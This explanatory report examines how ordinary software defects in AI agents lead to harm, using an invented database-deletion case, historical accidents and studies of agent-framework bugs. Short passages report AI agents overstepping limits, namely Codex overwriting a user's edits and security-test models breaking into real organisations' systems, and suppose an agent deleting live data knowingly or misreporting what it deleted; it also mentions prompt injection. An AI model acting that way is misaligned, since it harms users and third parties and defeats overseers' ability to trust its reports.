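# Ordinary software defects in AI systems that act on the outside world

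## What counts as an ordinary defect in an AI system that acts

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions, through software tools or a machine such as a car. Companies use agents to change databases, run cloud services, write and install code, and call other companies' software. Developers build agents largely from ordinary program code, which has the usual flaws, such as coding errors, wrong settings and false assumptions about the data. In an agent, such a flaw can delete records or move a vehicle before anyone has checked the action, whereas wrong text from a system that only displays text has no effect until a person acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, ascribes a heightened reliability risk to agents because they act autonomously and can directly affect other systems or the physical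 world.

### From an instruction to an action

Suppose an online shop keeps its customer records in a live database and has a test database with the same layout but invented customers. An employee tells an agent to empty the customer table in the test database before the next trial. Weeks earlier, a colleague had copied a settings file from the live system, so the address and password listed under "test database" are those of the live database.

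The instruction goes first to the harness, the ordinary program around the model. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the combined text to the model. The model is a large language model, a neural network that produces text and cannot access a database itself. It returns a tool call, a structured request to delete every row of the customer table in the test database, which is a sensible command for a test database. The harness parses the request, checks it against its rules, looks up the database's address in the settings file and attaches the credentials, the password or digital key that proves the request comes from an authorised account. The database is an outside system that a cloud company runs on its own machines. Because the credentials are valid, it deletes the records of 40,000 real customers and returns a success message. The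 harness adds that message to the text, the model replies that the test data are gone, and the run ends.

The programmer of a conventional program fixes the order of its steps in advance. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of an agent's steps as emerging during the run from the exchange between harness and model.

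Definitions of "harness" vary. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, uses the word for everything between the model's output and an external action, excluding the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts. It also puts the scope of credentials and the permission to act in separate layers of the harness. Proper limits in either layer would have protected the shop, but its rules allowed deletions in anything labelled "test" and its password opened the live database. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and counts tools and environment separately. The wider sense is more useful for tracing defects, because the code that parses a request or looks up an address can be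 wrong too.

### The chain from defect to harm

Research on dependable computing has terms for what went wrong in the shop. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault (or defect) as the cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Harm is what the failure then does to people, property or other systems.

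| Link | In the shop | What could keep it from going further |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The settings file lists the live address under "test database" | A colleague reviews the file, or a script compares it with the expected address |
| Error | The harness holds a connection to the live database and treats it as the test copy | The harness checks the database's own name before any deletion, or the password opens only the test copy |
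| Failure | The live customer table is empty | The shop restores a backup before it opens |
| Harm | Customers cannot log in and orders go missing | Staff recover the orders from payment records |

A defect can lie dormant for a long time. The wrong address did nothing until somebody ran a job that used it. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors also never cause a failure. The program may never need the faulty part of its state, or may overwrite it, or redundancy may catch the error, even redundancy that nobody designed for that purpose. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence that a system has no defects.

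The chain also repeats, because one system's failure is an external fault for the systems that depend on it. The empty table left by the shop's agent, for example, starts a new chain at the delivery firm that gets its addresses from that table.

In this vocabulary, a defect can lie outside the code. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy* has a class of configuration faults, which covers wrong settings of every kind. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists examples particular to agents, such as choosing a model that the software does not support or entering the wrong address for the model's provider. *When Agents Fail* (2026) adds defects in the prompt, the text that the developer writes for the model, such as a missing piece or an incorrect instruction.

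Requirements can also be defective. If the shop defines a test customer as any account without a purchase, every program can apply the definition correctly and the agent will still delete everyone who signed up this week and hasn't bought anything yet. Avižienis and colleagues class this as a specification fault, and note that people may recognise such a failure only by its consequences and may disagree over whether it was one. A defect can even be deliberate without being malicious, as when a manager gives the agent an administrator's password because one with narrower access would take a week to approve. Bad decisions of this kind often seem reasonable until something breaks.

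### Framework, application and model

Most developers build agents on a framework, a toolkit such as LangChain or CrewAI that supplies the loop, the parsing and the connections to models. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) studied 409 repaired bugs in five frameworks and distinguished three levels to define its scope.

A framework-level bug is a defect in the toolkit's own source code, and it can occur however capable the model is. The shop's defect would have been at this level if the settings file had held the right address and the toolkit had used a default instead. Zhang and colleagues found enough such cases to give them a category, "User Configuration Ignored". An application-level bug occurs when the developer who builds on the toolkit misuses its functions or makes an error in their own logic. The shop's wrong address is closest to this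 level. In a task-level failure, the code works as intended but the agent still misses its objective. For example, the model might request the deletion in the live database even though both databases are correctly labelled.

The levels matter because they indicate who can repair a problem and how many others need the repair. A framework defect can affect every application built on the toolkit, and the toolkit's maintainers can correct it once for all of them. An application defect has to be found by that application's developer. A task-level failure may leave nothing to correct in the usual sense.

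A programmer repairs a conventional program by finding the faulty line, changing it and running the same input again. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights adjusted together in training, and no single weight contains a rule for choosing the wrong database. The cause of that error may well be a flaw in training, which would make it a defect in the broad sense, but nobody can locate the fault in the weights. The output can also differ between two runs on the same prompt, so a successful second attempt is little evidence that the fault is gone.

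The developer can retrain the model, reword its instructions or add a check to the harness. Retraining and rewording make a mistake less frequent but don't rule it out, and they can worsen behaviour that was fine before. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to make its programming agent, Claude Code, less verbose. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse, and the company withdrew it four days later. A check in the harness can block a particular action, but the model's tendency remains and may show up in an action the check does not cover.

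It is often unclear whether the model or the harness (the code around it) needs the repair. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bug reports from four agent projects in which the fault appeared only when a particular model response occurred with particular harness code. In one, a model wrote a description of a code change and put some words between backticks, as programmers often do. The harness passed this valid text to the computer's command shell, which treats anything between backticks as a command to run, and those words vanished from the description. A programmer can locate and fix that defect. In another report, OpenAI's agent Codex had overwritten a user's edits to a file without asking. The user proposed that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying a change. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed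 at the model level".

Users proposed or demanded a change to the harness in 168 of the 255 reports. Developers accepted such a change in 62, attributed the problem to the model in 39, and joined the discussion without deciding where the defect was in 116. Chen and colleagues chose reports that had drawn discussion, so these shares do not describe agents in general. They show that people who can read the code disagree about where the defect is.

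A defect in the harness can also look like a weak model. For about two months in early 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's explanation that the cause was three separate problems in the harness, not the models. One was the instruction about verbosity. Another was a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness keep clearing it at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive.

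Sometimes a system fails even though every part appears to have worked. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the result is a wrong action for which no single component seems responsible. They sort failures into four levels (technical components, the agent's operating loop, its conduct, and the network and governance around it) and expect a severe incident to span several. Their scheme suits accident investigations, but the division by framework, application and task is more practical for deciding who should change which code.

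### Attacks, misuse and misaligned aims

The shop's table could have ended up empty for other reasons, and the database's log might look the same whatever the reason. An employee with a grudge could have ordered the agent to delete the customer records, which would be misuse. An outsider could have hidden an instruction in a customer's message that the agent processed, which is called prompt injection. Or the model could have identified the database as live in its reasoning, and the agent could have deleted the records anyway to complete its task.

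The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates such cases by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A fourth group, structural risks, comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. Most ordinary defects belong under mistakes, but the fit is imperfect because the definition depends on what the AI system knew, and many defects are in code that cannot be said to know anything.

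The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A defect such as a wrong address stays in place until somebody finds it, whereas an attacker searches for cases that the tests missed. Shah and colleagues argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the paper's scope. But by "severe" they mean significant harm to humanity, so their judgement has little bearing on much smaller harms such as lost databases, regional outages or car crashes.

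Shah and colleagues also say that the groups overlap, and the overlap with attacks is large. In dependable computing, an attack is a malicious fault from outside, and it usually succeeds only if the system already has a vulnerability, typically an unintended software flaw. Anthropic makes the same point about agents, writing that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. The administrator's password in the shop is an ordinary defect whether an intruder or a confused model uses it first.

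The line between a mistake and misalignment is harder to draw because it depends on the word "knowingly". Shah and colleagues extend that word to include an "instinctive" bias that a model has picked up in training. Some real cases are mixed. In one group of incidents, a wrong setting left security tests connected to the internet, although the prompt ruled out any connection, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged this closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to misalignment. It later judged the models' conduct misaligned as well, but still held that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

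### Acting on systems that belong to others

The shop owns its data but not the machines that store it. Agents do much of their work on such third-party systems, meaning machines that belong to someone other than the agent's developer or user. This weakens several of the barriers between a defect and the harm it could cause.

Testing is harder when an agent acts through a system that someone else owns. A developer cannot run thousands of trial payments through a bank's live service, and any test version the bank offers may behave differently from the real one. Avižienis and colleagues note that bought-in components may contain unknown faults and that their specifications may be incomplete or even incorrect. The owner can also change the system after the agent has been tested, so earlier results may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues list a changed tool schema, the format in which a tool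 expects its requests, among the things that can undermine an otherwise capable model.

The developer also sees only the part of the other system's state that its interface exposes. Suppose that the harness sends a payment request and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The bank may have made the payment or may never have received the request, and the shop cannot tell which. If the harness sends the request again, the customer may pay twice. Liu therefore requires that any tool that changes shared state be able to repeat an action without duplicating its effect, but with a third-party service this usually needs the provider's cooperation. The owner of the other system may see no more than the developer does. In the security-test incidents, the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report had not detected the intrusion.

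Undoing the action may be impossible. The shop can restore a backup on its own machines, but on someone else's the agent has only the operations that the interface offers, and often none of them can recall an e-mail or retrieve data that strangers have already downloaded. A driverless car cannot undo a collision. The people affected may also have had no chance to prepare. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. The shop trusts its cloud company in this sense, because it chose the company and signed a contract. A stranger whose account the agent debits by mistake has not agreed to depend on the shop, and has no reason to keep a safeguard against errors in the shop's settings file.

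## Accidents caused by software before AI agents

The online shop example is invented, but investigators have traced the same chain from defect to harm in real accidents, some decades older than the first AI agents. Four especially well-documented accidents involve a radiotherapy machine, a rocket, a power grid and an airliner. In all four, a fairly small flaw did great damage because a safeguard was missing or was suited to a different kind of failure.

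### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. There was never an official accident inquiry. The standard account is Leveson and Turner (1993), *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which draws on lawsuits, depositions and government records.

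The machine treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target with a beam current about 100 times greater than in electron treatment. For electron treatment, a turntable placed magnets in the beam's path to spread the electrons over a safe area. For X-rays, it placed the target and a filter there instead. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* (1995) that the basic hazard was the strong beam coming on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

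On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She noticed, changed the entry to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about eight seconds. Several programs were running on the computer at once and communicating through shared variables. One of them had already read the "x" and started to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays. Another program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. Nothing in the software compared the beam settings with the turntable position. A defect whose result depends on the accidental timing of two processes is called a race condition.

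The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the hospital's manuals did not explain. The screen also showed a dose of 6 units, although the operator had asked for 202. The reading was too low because the radiation had saturated the measuring chambers. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed and the beam struck the patient again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and the patient died five months after the accident.

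AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction, and another patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they found that the malfunction depended on the speed of editing. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

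A different defect caused the last of the six overdoses, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine was being prepared, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a shared variable. Leveson and Turner explain that any nonzero value made another routine check the turntable. The variable was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator happened to give the "set" command when the variable was zero, so the software skipped the check and turned the beam on with the turntable in a position meant only for a positioning light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL repaired the defect by setting the variable to the same nonzero value on every pass.

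An older model, the Therac-20, also had the Tyler bug. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine, and Leveson and Turner report that he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits independent of the computer kept the beam off. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it chose not to duplicate all of these circuits and mechanical interlocks, and relied on software for much of their function. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

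Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing bugs one at a time does not make such a machine safe, because "there will always be another bug". After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, so its designers did not need to predict the next error.

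### Ariane 501, 1996

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after its main engine started. It carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a routine that aligned the units before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, as happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the developers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

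The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after ignition. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three had a physical limit or a large safety margin, but nobody checked that reasoning against the new rocket's flight path.

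The failed conversion need not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That rule makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault and a healthy backup can take over. But the backup was running the same software under the same flight conditions, and it had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it began to break apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

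A ground test with simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the defect. But the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The full-flight simulations used a software model in place of the real units, partly because the project considered the units already fully qualified.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct, and criticised the opposite view. It also recommended that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data. A rocket in flight has no safe state to stop in. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did have one, so the right response to an error there was to shut off the beam.

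### The Northeast blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and parts of it had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the failure began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control-room operators did not know their alarms had stopped working.

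Nobody can watch every reading from a large grid, so operators rely on software that raises an alarm when a line disconnects or a measurement passes its limit. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until they overflowed its buffers. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting correct measurements, and the operators could have read these screen by screen if they had known they needed to. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so the lack of alarms made the grid look healthy. This was a silent failure, one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on.

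At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and its programs moved automatically to a standby machine. The alarm program was still stalled there, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, although the alarm program was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in, and no operator told them about the problem until 15:42.

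By then three high-voltage lines had failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying less than its rated load, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility had phoned at 14:32 to report that one of these lines had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had received no alarm and dismissed the report. Investigators found that FirstEnergy could still have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area (Los Angeles Times, *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*). Soon after 16:05, the failures spread across the region within minutes.

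Software was only part of the cause. NERC, which set reliability standards for the grid, objected in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and attributed the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow, and its alarm program had failed before. Still, the defect deprived the operators of most of two hours in which they could have acted. A simple safeguard would have been a separate program that checked for a regular signal from the alarm system and alerted the control room when the signal stopped.

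### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX entered passenger service in 2017 with a new software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The aircraft tended to pitch up, but Boeing wanted it to handle like earlier 737s (Fortune, 2020). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a control surface at the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used the reading from only one.

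On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, and the flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the aircraft reached Jakarta. The next day, with a different crew, it crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157.

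MCAS did what its designers had specified for a high nose, so these crashes did not require a coding error. The specification let a single faulty sensor trigger MCAS repeatedly. Boeing's requirements also contradicted each other, and its engineers implemented the more dangerous one. According to AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, MCAS violated Boeing's own guideline that it should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting" of the aircraft.

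Boeing relied on pilots to counteract any MCAS malfunction, but most of them didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not respond in time. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

The 2020 *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames faulty assumptions at Boeing and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both organisations suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months showed that the rules needed repair. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported that the FAA required MCAS to use both sensors before the aircraft could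 fly passengers again. Software that compares two sensors can detect a disagreement and avoid moving the tail, although it cannot determine which sensor is wrong.

### Perrow and normal accidents

The four inquiries found different causes, but the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine unexpectedly and spread. He called such accidents normal, even if they are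 rare, because they result from the way the system is built.

According to the theory, safety devices are less reliable than they seem, because every backup or alarm adds parts that can interact in new ways. FirstEnergy's standby server, for example, took over a stalled program and then failed too. Perrow concluded that society should give up a technology if an accident could be catastrophic and the alternatives were acceptable, as he thought they were for nuclear power.

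The theory's main weakness is that complexity and coupling have no agreed measure, so an analyst can call almost any system complex once it has had a surprising accident. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in 1999 that the theory fits very few accidents and that most have familiar causes, such as managers who ignore warnings. Researchers at Berkeley had also studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which appear complex and tightly coupled, and found organisations that ran them for long periods with few serious accidents.

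The four cases give Hopkins considerable support. An independent circuit, a ground test, a telephone call to the control room and a comparison of two sensors were all well within the engineers' abilities, and none required them to predict a bizarre combination of events. But Perrow could accept that each accident was preventable and still argue that no organisation will prevent them all. The Ariane developers examined every risky conversion and still misjudged one. Perrow's theory therefore explains particular accidents poorly, but it is still a good reason to limit how much damage any one failure can do.

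### Leveson and accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-author of the Therac-25 study, developed a more optimistic theory, most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. It treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as it stays within constraints, such as never turning on the strong beam without the target in place. Programs, operators, managers and regulators all help enforce these constraints. Each acts on the level below, receives feedback from it, and relies on some picture of its current state. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate. One of these controllers may omit a necessary action, take an unsafe one, act too early or too late, or stop at the wrong time, often because its picture of the system is false.

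On this view, an accident does not require any part to break. The Ariane main computer responded correctly to data that did not describe the rocket's actual state. FirstEnergy's operators did nothing because, as far as they could tell, all their lines were in service. The theory also explains why a defect that was harmless on the Therac-20 was fatal on the Therac-25. The code was much the same, but on the older machine something other than the software enforced the constraint.

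Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, adds that reliable software is not necessarily safe. Software can run correctly tens of thousands of times, as the Therac-25's did, and still be dangerous. It can also meet every requirement and be dangerous because a requirement is wrong. She holds that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She gives no count to support this, and the Therac-25 is an exception, as she and Turner acknowledged in 1993. The 737 MAX fits her claim well. Much of the Ariane accident does too, because the shutdown that led to the rocket's loss was a requirement.

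Her best evidence that strict control works is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Before then the Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average. In the following 54 years it lost none that was in the programme. The programme accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, and excludes estimated probabilities. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the programme's effect from that of everything else that changed, but the difference is large.

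A sceptic can answer that "inadequate control" describes every accident once it has happened. It is harder to find the inadequate control beforehand, when an analyst may be able to list hundreds of ways an action could be unsafe. Leveson rejects probabilities for software flaws, so her method gives little help in deciding which of these dangers deserve money and time. She proposes designing for the worst case instead. This works well when the worst case is easy to state and cheap to block, as with the Therac-25's beam, but it can become very expensive when there are many worst cases. The method also cannot cover a hazard that no one thinks to list.

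Leveson's theory is more useful to a developer than Perrow's because it leads to questions the developer can answer, such as which program enforces a limit and how an operator would learn that the program had stopped enforcing it. Perrow's theory is a warning that hazards remain after the developer has answered those questions.

### What carries over to AI agents

The lesson that applies most directly to AI agents is the value of a safeguard that does not depend on the software it guards. The Therac-20's circuits kept the beam off whatever the reason for the wrong setting. In the online shop, a password limited to the test database would keep the agent out of other databases, whatever had gone wrong in the agent.

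The warnings about reuse also apply to AI agents. Leveson and Turner write that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. A year of editing code on developers' own computers without trouble shows little about how an agent will behave with access to a live cloud account, just as years of Ariane 4 flights showed little about how its software would behave on Ariane 5. A developer who has a second copy of a model check the first one's actions may have repeated the design of Ariane 5's backup, because both copies can miss the same errors.

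People who supervise agents are often in the same position as the Therac-25's operator, who could not see the patient and had only the machine's own reading of the dose. If an agent empties the live database but reports that it emptied the test one, because the success message looks the same for both, a person reading the report cannot detect the error. Asking people to approve each action will not help much unless they can see independent evidence of what the action will do. Frequent harmless interruptions make the problem worse because they teach people to continue without checking.

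Other lessons transfer less well, because engineers could describe, repeat and limit the behaviour of the older systems more easily. It is easy to exaggerate this difference, though.

Ariane's measuring units had a detailed written specification, so the investigators could identify exactly what was missing from it. An agent usually receives its task in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and nobody can write down the right response to every situation it may meet. The older systems were not always well specified either. Leveson and Turner report that when the US Food and Drug Administration examined AECL's documents in 1986, an internal memo noted an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications and of a software test plan. A written specification also gives no protection when the dangerous behaviour is part of it, as with MCAS.

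Investigators could also replay the older failures. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board ran the software with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the chain of events. An agent's output can differ between runs on the same prompt, so an investigator may never see its failure again. Failures in conventional software can be nearly as hard to reproduce. AECL's engineers twice failed to reproduce a Therac-25 malfunction that had just injured someone. But once Hager knew the timing, he could produce the malfunction at will, and AECL could check that its repair worked.

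The most important difference between these older systems and AI agents is probably the range of possible actions. MCAS could move one control surface, and the Therac-25 had one beam, so engineers could name the dangerous state in advance and build a device to prevent it. An agent that can type commands into a computer can do almost anything its account permits, including things its developer has never considered. This weakens Leveson's approach, which depends on stating the constraints beforehand, and makes agents more like the complex systems that worried Perrow.

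Tight coupling, however, is often a design choice in agents. The Ariane computers had a fraction of a second before the rocket was lost, and no design could have given a person time to intervene. An agent doesn't have to delete 40,000 customer records at once. The shop could set its database to mark the records as deleted but keep them for a week, which would take a little extra storage.

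## Where defects arise in an AI agent

Three studies have catalogued defects in the software around a model, using public bug reports, code fixes and developers' questions. The code that trains the model can also contain defects.

### The five layers of a framework

Zhang and colleagues took their 409 repaired bugs from the public repositories of LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They stopped collecting in August 2025 and left out bugs in test code and side tools. They then assigned each bug to a layer according to what the repaired code does.

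| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Bugs | Repairs that came with a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Commands to start and stop, messages between agents | A running loop, delivered messages, activity records | 54 | 31% |
| Action | A tool call | A real operation and its result | 62 | 61% |
| Knowledge | Messages, documents and results worth keeping | The stored context that a later step needs | 56 | 45% |
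| Intelligence | Instructions and context | A request in the model's format, then a parsed reply | 101 | 47% |
| Orchestration | A task and one or more agents | A decision about who acts next and when to stop | 82 | 66% |

The other 54 bugs were in documentation.

The infrastructure layer keeps agents running and records what they do. A bug in this layer caused Langflow, a program for building agents, to log wrong figures about its database activity. As a result, developers had trouble seeing which database operations an agent had carried out.

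Defects can arise in the action layer, which turns requests into real operations. AutoGen's search tool, for example, closed its connection to the search service too early, and later calls failed.

The knowledge layer stores what an agent will need later. LangChain's chat history lost the details of tool calls when it saved a conversation. An agent that resumes from such a history can see what it wrote earlier but not which tools it called, so it may well repeat an action.

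The fourth layer is called intelligence, but it consists largely of translation code. It puts instructions into the format that a particular model accepts and converts the reply into something a program can use. AutoGen, for example, could send a model several system messages, which carry the developer's standing instructions, but one of Google's Gemini models responded only to the last. If the first message had told the agent never to touch live data, the model would have worked without that rule. AutoGen's developers fixed the bug by merging the messages into one.

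The orchestration layer sets the order of work. In one AutoGen bug, the workflow manager failed to activate any agent for a plan that contained loops, and the workflow ended early.

Zhang and colleagues draw most attention to the intelligence layer, which connects the framework to the model. It had the most bugs, 25% of the total, but only 47% of its repairs came with a test, compared with 66% for orchestration. They suggest that developers lack good ways to simulate an outside model in a test. If a repair has no test, a later change can bring the bug back without anyone noticing.

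The worry should be broader, because repairs to the knowledge and infrastructure layers came with tests even less often, and only about half of repairs across all five layers had them. The 25% is a share of reported bugs, not a rate per line of code, and it varies a lot between frameworks. CrewAI had 23 bugs in orchestration and only 6 in the intelligence layer, while AutoGen had 42 in the intelligence layer, probably because it supports many different models.

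Zhang and colleagues identified the trigger for 273 of the bugs, and 251 of these depended on how the user had configured the system. Model settings were the most common factor. Some bugs appeared only when a particular model was used with a particular piece of connecting code, as with the Gemini model and its system messages. A company that switches its agent to a better model may therefore expose an existing defect that its tests with the old model would not have found.

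A company that runs agents on two frameworks as backups for each other cannot assume that they will fail independently. Zhang and colleagues looked for 35 of the bugs in the other frameworks and found that 16 had a counterpart in at least one. They chose the 35 partly from features that all the frameworks share, so the rate across all bugs is probably lower.

### Failures without an error message

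More than half of the 409 bugs caused a crash or an explicit error, which at least makes the failure visible to the user, although an agent may still respond to the error with a worse action. Zhang and colleagues also identified three rarer symptoms that an earlier study of such frameworks had not treated as separate categories. Together they account for 46 bugs, and all three can occur while the agent appears to work normally.

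In 14 cases the framework ignored a user's setting. One LangChain user asked for four GPUs, but the software ran everything on the CPU, which slowed the user's work. If the ignored setting had limited which tables an agent could change, the agent could still have changed tables that its owner believed were off limits. Some of these bugs arise because one function receives a setting but never passes it to the function that needs it, which rarely produces an error message.

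In a related bug, CrewAI silently used an OpenAI model for planning when users turned that feature on, even if they had chosen another company's model for their agents. Users without an OpenAI key got an authentication error, but those with a key on the same machine might have sent data to OpenAI without knowing it.

Twenty cases involved errors in the sequence of steps, such as running them in the wrong order, stopping early, carrying on too long or skipping a tool call. The order can determine whether a mistake is recoverable, since a backup made after a deletion can't restore what was deleted. Repeating steps is just as risky. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* describes a Langflow bug in which a wrong run setting caused the whole sequence to run several times, duplicating its tool calls, which could include payments.

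The remaining 12 cases involved incomplete or incorrect activity records. AutoGen's log of calls to the model left out the list of tools available to the model. If an agent with this defect deleted a table it should have archived, an investigator could not tell from the log whether the model had failed to use an archiving tool or had never been given one, and the two explanations call for different repairs.

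### What the three studies agree on

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* covers a wider range of software than Zhang and colleagues do. It analyses 385 faults from 40 repositories, which include finished applications and libraries, although 234 of the faults come from frameworks. The largest of its four groups, infrastructure and reliability, has 155 faults, mostly caused by incompatible software packages and poor error handling. The next largest, agent reasoning and control, has 86.

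The most common root cause, at 28%, was a data mismatch, in which one component produces data in a form the next was not built to handle. The second most common, at 22%, was dependency drift, in which an outside library changes and the agent's code is no longer compatible with it.

The researchers then asked 145 developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant each of 34 fault types was in practice. The average rating was 3.97, and 122 of the developers said that the classification broadly matched their experience. This is fairly weak confirmation, because the researchers recruited partly from the top contributors to the same repositories, fewer than half of the respondents had worked with agents for a year, and it is easy to call a fault relevant when it appears on a list.

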